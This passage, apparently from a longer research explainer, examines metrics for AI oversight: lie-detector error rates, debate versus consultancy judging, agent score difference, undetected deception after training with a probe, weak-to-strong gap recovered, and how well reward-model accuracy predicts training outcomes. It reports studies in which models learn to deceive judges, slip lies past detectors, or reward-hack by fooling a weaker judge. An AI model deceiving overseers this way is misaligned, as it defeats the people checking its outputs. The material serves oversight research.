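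Estimating the false alarm rate takes a similar number of responses. Ten false alarms in 10,000 honest responses give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. This interval assumes independent responses, and 20 variations on one prompt provide less evidence than 20 unrelated prompts. A larger sample also doesn't help if it comes from different traffic than the detector will monitor. A million Dolly prompts would set the threshold precisely for Dolly but wouldn't reduce false alarms on ToxicChat.

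When deception is rare, a team can estimate a detector's FPR from live traffic without labeling it. Almost all of the traffic is honest, so the share of transcripts that the detector flags is close to its FPR. In the example with 100,000 transcripts, the detector flags 1.09% of them, and its FPR is 1%. A team can therefore set the threshold on a large sample of its own recent traffic and adjust it when the flagged share drifts, though a rise could also mean that deception has become more common.

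The TPR is much harder to measure on live traffic. At a base rate of 0.1%, a team would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100 deceptive ones. If the detector caught 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its TPR would still run from 89% to 98%.

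## Does debate beat other oversight methods under every metric?

When people can't verify a model's answers, they can use a lie detector or have a strong model help the judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Research on the second approach is called scalable oversight, because the supervision has to keep working as models become more capable than their supervisors. The best-known method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Judges usually pick the right answer more often with debate than with consultancy, its main competitor. But in many of those comparisons, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and debate can lose if the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

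### Debate, consultancy and a judge working alone

In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers to a question, usually over several rounds, and a judge chooses between them. Supporters of debate hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. In consultancy, a single strong model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. Random consultancy assigns the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Open consultancy lets the consultant argue for the answer it picks as correct. The usual baseline is a judge who answers without help.

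*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The judge then chose between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. The table shows how often judges were right.

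| Method | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | **76%** | **88%** |
| Random consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |

Debate also did better on the other metrics in this study. Human judges stated how confident they were, and their Brier scores were better after debates than after consultancies. Debate was more accurate at every confidence cut-off. For instance, when human judges of debates without live questions set aside every judgment below 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right.

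*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strengths judged. Debate beat random consultancy across the tasks, but its advantage over a judge working alone was less consistent. Debate helped most of the judges when they could not see the source text. On mathematics, science and logic questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, it helped weaker judges little or not at all. When Gemini 1.5 Pro itself was the judge, debate made its answers to these questions worse.

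### How often the consultant is right

Random consultancy is a weak competitor because a judge who always believes the consultant can be right only half the time. More generally, suppose the consultant argues for the right answer on a share q of the questions. If the judge's accuracy is a on those questions and b on the rest, then

judge accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 95% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 70% of the time when arguing for the wrong one, so a is 0.95 and b is 0.30. Suppose also that debate leads the same judge to the right answer 82% of the time.

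| Consultant argues for the right answer | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 62.5% | **82%** |
| 80% of the time | 82% | 82% |
| 90% of the time | **88.5%** | 82% |

The judge is equally gullible in every row. Consultancy overtakes debate only because the consultant is right more often.

The result also depended on the metric when Kenton and colleagues let the model choose which answer to argue for. It chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden source text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other questions, the two methods were about equal for the strongest judge, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. But when the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed the error far more often with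 debate than with consultancy. A researcher who looks only at overall accuracy would miss this, because most of the model's choices were right.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong metric for alignment. Under their OpenTrust protocol, the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge using OpenTrust would be right just as often. But because this judge checks nothing, the model would earn the same approval by lying.

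Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better the model does by telling the truth:

agent score difference = ln p_true − ln p_false

Here p_true is the judge's probability for the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p_false is the judge's probability for the false answer after the model has argued for that. They come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference ln p_true − ln p_false is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero and the model gains nothing by arguing for the true answer instead of the false one.

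In a debate between identical models that speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side counts as the agent, so p_false equals 1 − p_true. The score difference then depends only on how much the judge believes the true answer, which is much the same thing that judge accuracy measures. The new metric therefore mainly changes the results for consultancy.

To avoid infinite scores, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues computed their results with Brier scores instead of logarithms. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false), which is 0.4 in the example and can never exceed 2. The two versions can rank judges differently. Suppose a very suspicious judge gives truthful models a probability of 0.10 and liars 0.01, while another judge gives them 0.90 and 0.20. The suspicious judge scores higher under the logarithmic version, 2.30 to 1.50, but the other judge scores higher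 under the Brier version, 1.40 to 0.18. If the judge's score will be used as a training reward, the evaluation should use the same formula as the training.

The experiment used 100 grade-school maths problems, each with a plausible wrong answer, and GPT-4o mini as the only judge. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. It also tested a method in which the judge reads one argument and cannot ask questions, as a simple model of training on human feedback.

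| Method | Agent score difference | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | **1.366 to 1.423** | **−0.158 to −0.142** |
| Judge alone | 1.235 | −0.238 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.629 to −0.545 |

Higher is better in both columns. The judge does well alone because the problems are easy enough for it to favor the right answer without help, so a model that argues for the truth usually agrees with the judge. Consultancy comes last, probably because the consultant persuaded the judge when the judge asked it questions.

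Both columns rank the four methods in the same order, but the second is not an independent check. It is the judge's Brier score with the sign changed, on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, calculated on the assumption that the agent tells the truth more often when the method rewards truth more. At the score differences in the table, the agent would be truthful about 80% of the time in debate and 58% in consultancy.

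Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues did not run OpenTrust itself, in which the judge blindly trusts the model, but they say it would beat any oversight method that pairs a weak judge with a strong model. Whether it would depends on the metric. On this scale, a judge who is always certain scores −2 for every mistake, so blind trust would beat the best debate result only if the model was right at least 93% of the time.

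### Accuracy for answers, score difference for training

The objection is convincing if the judge's verdicts will be used to train the model, because an honest model may not stay honest once training rewards persuasion. Khan and colleagues found a hint of this danger in consultancy, where judge accuracy fell when they selected the most persuasive of several arguments. The same selection raised accuracy in debate.

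For someone who needs an answer now and is not training a model, believing the model may be the best policy available if it is right 95% of the time and the judge alone is right only 60% of the time. In that case, ranking by accuracy gives the correct result. The 95% figure applies only to that model on that kind of question.

The score difference also has problems as a guide to training. It relies on models that researchers have told to argue for a false answer, and these may lie less skilfully than a model that has learned to deceive. Averaging can also hide questions on which lying is rewarded more than honesty. Suppose one method has a score difference of +1 on 90 questions and −1 on the other ten, while a second has +0.5 on all 100. The first has the higher average, 0.8 to 0.5, but a model that always chooses the larger reward would lie on ten questions under the first method and none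 under the second. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst cases, which would reveal these questions.

Researchers can also penalize blind trust without asking any model to lie. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming and logic problems and a weaker one judge each answer correct or incorrect. They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for recognizing correct answers and the F1 for recognizing incorrect ones, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. One of their models solved 73.7% of the programming problems. A judge that always believed it would have an accuracy of 73.7% but a macro-F1 of only 0.42, because the judge's F1 for recognizing incorrect answers would be zero.

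The baseline was open consultancy, so the consultant never had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. Adding a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and had no clear effect on the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. They did not reject noticeably more right ones, so their plain accuracy probably rose too.

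Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that did not benefit, judges working without a critic verified the answer themselves in 61% to 82% of their correct verdicts, but judges with a critic did so in only 16% to 53%. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, the result is better evidence for debate than a win over random consultancy, at least on problems where the judge can check a specific objection.

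### Human judges and confirmation bias

People who know that a model is usually right may defer to it even when they should not. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They could question a GPT-3.5 model that had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate.

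| | Read both arguments | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **73%** | 69% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | **0.329** |

People who had read both arguments were more accurate, but those who had not had better Brier scores. The difference in accuracy could easily be chance, whereas the difference in Brier score is statistically significant (p = 0.006). Recchia and colleagues explain that people who had not seen both arguments trusted the model more and stated higher confidence, which improved their Brier scores because the model was usually right. They warn that this may not hold elsewhere. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate, and an overseer probably cares most about those cases. Always accepting the model's answers would have been 75% accurate, which is higher than either group's accuracy.

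A second study in the same paper gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half of them also received suggestions from the model on what to check, but this did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Other experiments with people are more favorable to debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Debate also seemed to bring confidence closer to accuracy, while consultancy tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

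Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report a larger improvement. They chose obscure scientific and technological developments as topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

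Debate leads here by 19 percentage points in improvement but by only 9 in final accuracy, because the debate group started 10 points lower. Judges in that group would have improved by nearly 9 points, from 41% to 50%, if they had tossed a coin after the debate. There is real evidence that debate helped (p = 0.028), but the group's final accuracy of 57.6% is poor for a choice between two answers.

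Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

### Undetected deception after training

A more direct way to test a training signal is to train a model on it and see how the model behaves. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using a lie detector instead of a debate. A linear probe scored truthful and deceptive answers to the same question. Flagged answers went to a simulated expert who preferred the truth, and the rest went to a simulated cheap labeler who preferred a good lie. As a result, lies beat the truthful answer about 73% of the time when the probe missed them and about 12% of the time when it flagged them. The researchers then trained the model on these preferences.

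The main metric was the undetected-deception rate, the share of the trained model's responses that are deceptive and that the detector does not flag. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies during labeling, this rate fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 for every model, so it barely distinguished models whose undetected-deception rates differed by 20 points.

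The probe's AUROC is measured on a fixed set of answers, but training changes the model's answers. If undetected lies earn the highest reward, the model can learn to tell lies that the probe misses. The outcome also depends on how deceptive the model was before the final stage of training. Larger models were already less deceptive at that point, which explains part of their advantage.

The probe's threshold, which AUROC ignores, also matters a great deal. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), an earlier study from the research group FAR.AI, varied the share of lies the detector caught during labeling. When the detector caught more than 80%, the trained model lied in less than 25% of its responses. When it caught 60% to 70%, a model trained with the same algorithm lied in more than 85%.

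The undetected-deception rate is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it leaves out several things:

- It ignores lies that the detector catches, so a model that always lies and always gets caught has a rate of zero.
- It depends on the threshold used in the final test. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as detected only if the probe scored it above 0.999, a strict standard that raises the rate.
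- It ignores false alarms. Probes trained on a different dataset led to nearly the same rates when set to catch at least 90% of lies, but for the Qwen models they flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. A team paying experts to review every flag would see a large difference between two probes that this metric treats as almost equal.

The rate is also only as reliable as the labels. GPT-4o labeled each response as deceptive or not, and its labels matched those of human labelers 86% of the time.

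### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong training is another form of oversight, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in 2023 and measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy achieved − weak accuracy) / (ceiling − weak accuracy)

The weak accuracy is the weaker model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. A value of 0% means the strong model is no more accurate than its supervisor, and 100% means it is as accurate after training on the weak labels as it would be after training on correct ones.

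The metric can favor the smaller improvement. Compare two experiments:

| | Weak accuracy | Accuracy achieved | Ceiling | Gain | Errors removed | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 75% | 90% | **15 points** | **38%** | 50% |
| Second | 80% | 86% | 88% | 6 points | 30% | **75%** |

The first experiment improves accuracy more and removes a larger share of the errors, but the second recovers a larger share of its gap because its gap was smaller. The share of the gap recovered is the right measure of how much is lost by using weak labels instead of correct ones, while the accuracy achieved is the right measure for deciding which system to use.

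If two methods share the same weak accuracy and the same ceiling, gap recovered and accuracy always rank them in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the tasks or models differ, and averaging over tasks is enough to reverse them. Suppose weak accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 90% on one task, while on a second task they are 80% and 88%. One method reaches 75% on the first task but doesn't improve on the second, while another doesn't improve on the first but reaches 86% on the second. The first method has the higher average accuracy, 77.5% to 73%, but the second has the higher average gap recovered, 37.5% to 25%.

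Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used the same kind of measure in one of the first tests of debate as a training method for a capable model. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve maths problems, with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received more reward when the solver received less.

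The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for the ceiling, a model trained with the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, which sounds more impressive than an improvement of about 2 percentage points. The 45% figure is also sensitive to small changes in the ceiling. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, the same improvement would be 66% of the gap.

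The share of the gap recovered also depends on where the gap starts. Weak-to-strong research measures it from the supervisor's own accuracy, which was 66.7% here. By that definition, debate recovered 76% of the gap and the baseline recovered 56%. None of these choices changes which method won, but the 45% is not comparable with figures from weak-to-strong papers, which measure a different quantity.

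Peak accuracy may understate debate's practical advantage. As the baseline trained, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because the model was learning to fool the judge. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. A team without correct answers to check against cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so it would care more about this stability than about the 2 points. But the stability depended on strict word limits for the critic. In early runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

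## Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

In the debate-training experiment, a judge supplied the reward. Developers often use a reward model instead, and usually compare reward models by how often each ranks two responses correctly. This accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model will choose among finished responses, but a much weaker guide to how well it will train a model. In one set of experiments, training with a reward model that scored 73% on a leading benchmark produced a worse model than training with one that scored 50%.

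### From preference pairs to rewards

The training data for a reward model are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person or an AI judge preferred. The reward model gives each response a reward r, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training minimizes the log loss of this probability. If the preferred response has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the probability and the loss unchanged, so a reward of 2 has meaning only relative to the other response's reward.

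Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. It resembles AUROC but compares only responses to the same prompt. Like AUROC, it doesn't measure how far apart the two rewards are, although the training loss depends on that difference.

Reward models have two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the language model, called the policy, writes responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving the policy too far from the starting model.

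### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-four accuracy

Suppose each test prompt has one best response and three worse ones, which gives three pairs to rank. Reward model M ranks all three pairs wrongly on 12% of prompts and makes no other mistakes. Model N ranks one pair wrongly on 30% of prompts.

| | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| M | 88% | **88%** |
| N | **90%** | 70% |

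A reward model picks the wrong response to a prompt if it misranks even one of that prompt's pairs, so N's scattered errors lead to more wrong picks than M's concentrated ones. If a model ranks a share e of the pairs wrongly, its best-of-four accuracy lies between 1 − 3e and 1 − e. A model that makes less than a third as many pairwise errors as another must therefore also have higher best-of-four accuracy.

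Best-of-four accuracy also has a limitation, because it treats every wrong pick as equally bad. If N's wrong picks are 0.1 worse than the best response on some quality scale, and M's are 0.5 worse, N loses an average of 0.03 per prompt and M loses 0.06, so N would be the better choice after all.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports both metrics for 24 reward models, some of which are general language models acting as judges. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation of it for teenagers. Each prompt suits one of the four responses, and the reward model should score that response highest.

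Only four of the 276 pairs of models change order between the two averages. One of the four is at the top of the table, where Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B leads on pairs (69.97% to 69.77%) but the much larger Qwen3-235B leads on best-of-four (49.27% to 49.16%). These gaps are too small to mean anything. In the largest reversal, one model leads by 1.7 points on pairs and trails by 0.7 on best-of-four.

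Large reversals are rare here because the models' errors cluster to a similar degree. If errors on the three pairs were independent, a model with 70% pairwise accuracy would find the best response 34% of the time, but the Skywork model finds it 49% of the time. The clustering varies somewhat. On chat prompts, two ways of using Qwen2.5-7B as a judge have the same pairwise accuracy, 60.75%, but best-of-four accuracies of 40.5% and 36.9%.

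How ties are scored can matter more than which of these two metrics is used. When Llama 3.1 8B rates each response from 1 to 10, it gets only 30% of pairs right, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because it often gives both responses the same rating, which Zhou and Li count as an error. It would score higher if ties earned half credit, as they do in AUROC.

Neither accuracy measures whether a model's ranking stays the same when the prompt is reworded. Zhou and Li wrote each prompt in three ways and checked whether a model ranked all four responses identically each time. The Skywork model gave identical rankings in 58% of cases and Qwen3-235B in 16%, though the two models are almost equal on both accuracies.

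### RewardBench 2: good at picking, poor at predicting training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, math and safety. In five of them, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

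To see whether the score predicts best-of-N results, the team had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, write 16 answers to each question from seven other evaluations, and had 113 reward models choose among the answers. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. The team chose a weak model to write the answers because stronger ones were right so often that the choice mattered little. The correlation may therefore be lower for the models that most people use.

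The results were different when the reward models were used for training. The team trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, six of which are in the table, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column shows the trained model's average score over nine evaluations, which was 54.1 before training. These scores are not comparable with those in the best-of-16 column, which come from a different set of evaluations.

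| Starting point of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | **72.9** | **56.4** | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 55.6 | 51.5 | **60.7** |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark identifies very bad reward models, such as those that the team deliberately trained on flipped preferences. Above a score of about 50, it is little help in predicting how good the trained model will be. Nine reward models from the Tulu line scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and higher benchmark scores did not go with better results. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's training runs.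 This may hide differences in how long training kept improving the model, which would matter to a developer who cannot test every checkpoint.

The three reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the top best-of-16 results, but the models trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so sharing a base model with the policy was not enough for good training results. The preference data is an unlikely explanation, because one of the three was trained on the same data as most of the successful reward models. Changing the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not close the gap either.

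The cause remains unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they started from, which might distort training when the policy is a different model. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three mismatched reward models, all from the same starting point. The researchers sensibly recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model but applying it to a model from the policy's lineage.

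### Reward variance

A reward model can also rank responses correctly and still teach slowly, if it gives them nearly the same reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the rewards for the responses that the policy is likely to write to a given prompt:

reward variance = average of (reward − mean reward)²

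Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a good, a middling or a bad response, with true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Two reward models score the responses as follows.

| | Good | Middling | Bad | Ranking accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | **100%** | 0.00007 |
| Q | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 67% | **0.19** |

Training pushes each response up or down in proportion to its reward minus the mean. P pushes the good response up by 0.01 units, and Q pushes it up by 0.6. In the simplest kind of policy, where training can adjust the probability of each response separately, average true quality initially rises 40 times as fast with Q as with P, even though Q ranks the bad response above the middling one.

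Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own reward, however accurate the reward model is. When the variance is low, the gradient that drives training is small and cannot grow quickly.

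A second theorem shows that, for any policy of the simple kind in the example, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while some almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate model works quickly because it gives one good response a far higher reward than all the others. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Both theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps, so experiments are needed to show whether the effect matters in practice.

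In the main experiment, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences and made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half the prompts. This kept every ranking correct but left almost no difference in reward between responses to those prompts. The perfectly accurate sixth model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs, an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward.

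Which reward model trains the better policy depends on when and how one measures. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may start to fall as the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Accurate reward models also typically reach a given true reward with less change to the policy. A team with little computing time might prefer a reward model that improves the policy faster, even if it is less accurate, while a team that wants to keep the policy close to its starting point might prefer the more accurate one.

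The team also calculated how strongly different properties correlated with the increase in true reward after one epoch, and the table gives the results for four versions of the experiment. On-policy accuracy is ranking accuracy on the policy's own responses. The last column averages reward variance with accuracy on both the policy's and other models' responses.

| Version | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
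|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | **0.94** |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | **0.89** |
| Pythia-1B, different fine-tuning data | 0.26 | 0.05 | **0.29** |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | **0.73** |

Variance has a stronger correlation than accuracy in every row, but on its own it correlates strongly only in the first. Each row uses only six reward models, including the artificial one, whose perfect accuracy and very low variance make accuracy look worse. The more reliable conclusion is that a reward model needs both accuracy and variance.

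Tests with public reward models support this. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested but the lowest accuracy. When Pythia-1B was trained with it, its own reward rose more than any other reward model's did, but the true reward rose least. The best reward model also differed between policies, which a benchmark that ignores the policy cannot show.

### What changes when training normalizes rewards

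Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by 100 without making the reward model any more informative, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same scale. In an additional test on Pythia-1B, they instead divided each model's rewards by the square root of its average variance within prompts. True improvement's correlation with variance fell from 0.41 to 0.28, and its correlation with on-policy accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.42. Six reward models are too few to establish such a small shift, but it is in the expected direction.

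Both methods use one scale for all prompts, whereas group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, normalizes the rewards for each prompt separately. It subtracts the mean reward of the responses to that prompt and divides by their standard deviation. Reward model P's 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 then become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same values the true qualities would give. Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by 0.001 makes almost no difference, and with only two responses per prompt, the normalized rewards depend only on which response scored higher.

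The theorem on slow training is about raw rewards, so it does not settle how a perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model would do under GRPO. The team did not test that combination, but they did try GRPO with the four public reward models. On a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, one of the four had clearly led under RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. It raised true reward by 0.32, compared with 0.27 to 0.28 for the others. Under GRPO, that reward model produced the smallest increase, though the four results were too close to rank reliably.

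Normalizing rewards within each prompt removes the penalty for rewards that differ only slightly, but it also discards the information that a preference was weak. If two responses are equally good and their rewards differ by 0.01 through chance, GRPO gives that difference as much weight as a real one.

### Errors that help training

Ranking accuracy also counts every wrongly ranked pair as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some reward errors do no harm and others speed up training. The analysis uses a simplified policy in which the push on each response is its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the mean reward.

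Suppose the policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The mean reward is −0.62. Training pushes each response up or down by its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean. The push is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the excellent response and 0.20 × 1.42, or about 0.28, for the mediocre one. Training therefore favors the mediocre response at first and can then stall for a very long time with the policy mostly writing that response. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre response −1, training would push it down slightly and raise the excellent one directly.

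Errors fall into three groups:

- **Harmful:** giving a bad response a higher reward than the best one, which the policy can learn to exploit, or giving a common bad response a middling reward, which can make training stall.
- **Benign:** misjudging a response that the policy almost never writes, or one whose reward is below the policy's average anyway, so that training does not make it more likely.
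- **Beneficial:** giving a low reward to a mediocre response that would otherwise distract the policy from a better one.

Shang and colleagues turned this into a harm-aware ranking accuracy. For one preferred and one rejected response, the reward model passes if

reward of rejected response < max(reward of preferred response, policy's average reward)

When a prompt has several rejected responses, the one with the highest reward has to meet the condition. Suppose the policy's average reward for a prompt is 0.5, and a reward model gives the preferred response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because both rewards are below the average and training will make both responses less likely.

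The new metric is never lower than ordinary accuracy, and it can be too lenient. Giving an excellent preferred response a below-average reward is a serious mistake, but the metric does not penalize it if the rejected response also scores below average. This is hard to fix because the preference data do not show how good the preferred response is.

The team tested the metric by training four language models with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. It also led to lower regret, which is the share of the possible improvement that a developer loses by choosing the reward model with the best score. If the best available reward model would raise true reward by 0.50 and the chosen one raises it by 0.45, the regret is 10%.

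But the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a single correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The improvement over ordinary accuracy appeared across several settings, which makes it more credible, but the metric is still a poor basis for choosing a reward model. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

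Shang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results: a ranking contains little information about the size of the true reward, and benchmarks may lack the prompts and responses that matter in training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the outcome much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts, which supports the second reason. A team choosing a reward model should therefore at least measure accuracy on its own training prompts.

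The same theory applies to partial credit when a program checks the responses. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B to meet two requirements at once, such as starting the response with a verb. If one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed, so the result shows one way that training can stall but not that partial credit is generally bad.

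### What accuracy hides about calibration

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability for every pair, but ranking accuracy does not measure whether that probability is right. Three hypothetical reward models each favor the better response in 80% of pairs, and each assigns one fixed probability to whichever response it favors. The last column is a one-sided Brier score, which squares overestimates and counts underestimates as zero.

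| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | One-sided Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 80% | 0.244 | 0.681 | **0.052** |
| 0.80 | 80% | **0.160** | **0.500** | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0.196 | 0.929 | 0.196 |

The second reward model is calibrated and ranks first under both the Brier score and log loss. The overconfident model ranks second under the Brier score but last under log loss.

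The one-sided score penalizes overrating, which matters because best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both favor responses with high rewards and so tend to find the ones that the reward model overrates. But the score is not proper. It ranks the timid model first, and a reward model that states the probability that a single response is acceptable can get a perfect score by always answering zero. The one-sided score is useful only alongside a proper score, such as the ordinary Brier score.

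When two answers are equally good, there is no correct ranking to test, and a calibrated reward model should give each about a 50% chance of being preferred. The Ties domain in RewardBench 2 tests something close to this, with questions such as naming a color of the rainbow. Every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be wider than the spread among the correct answers.

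Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the benchmark, averages 84.7 on the other five domains, compared with 78.5 for the judge LMUnit-llama3.1-70b. On Ties, however, Skywork scores 81.2 and LMUnit scores 90.6. Ties only partly tests calibration, because multiplying all the rewards by ten would make every preference far more confident without changing how the gaps compare.

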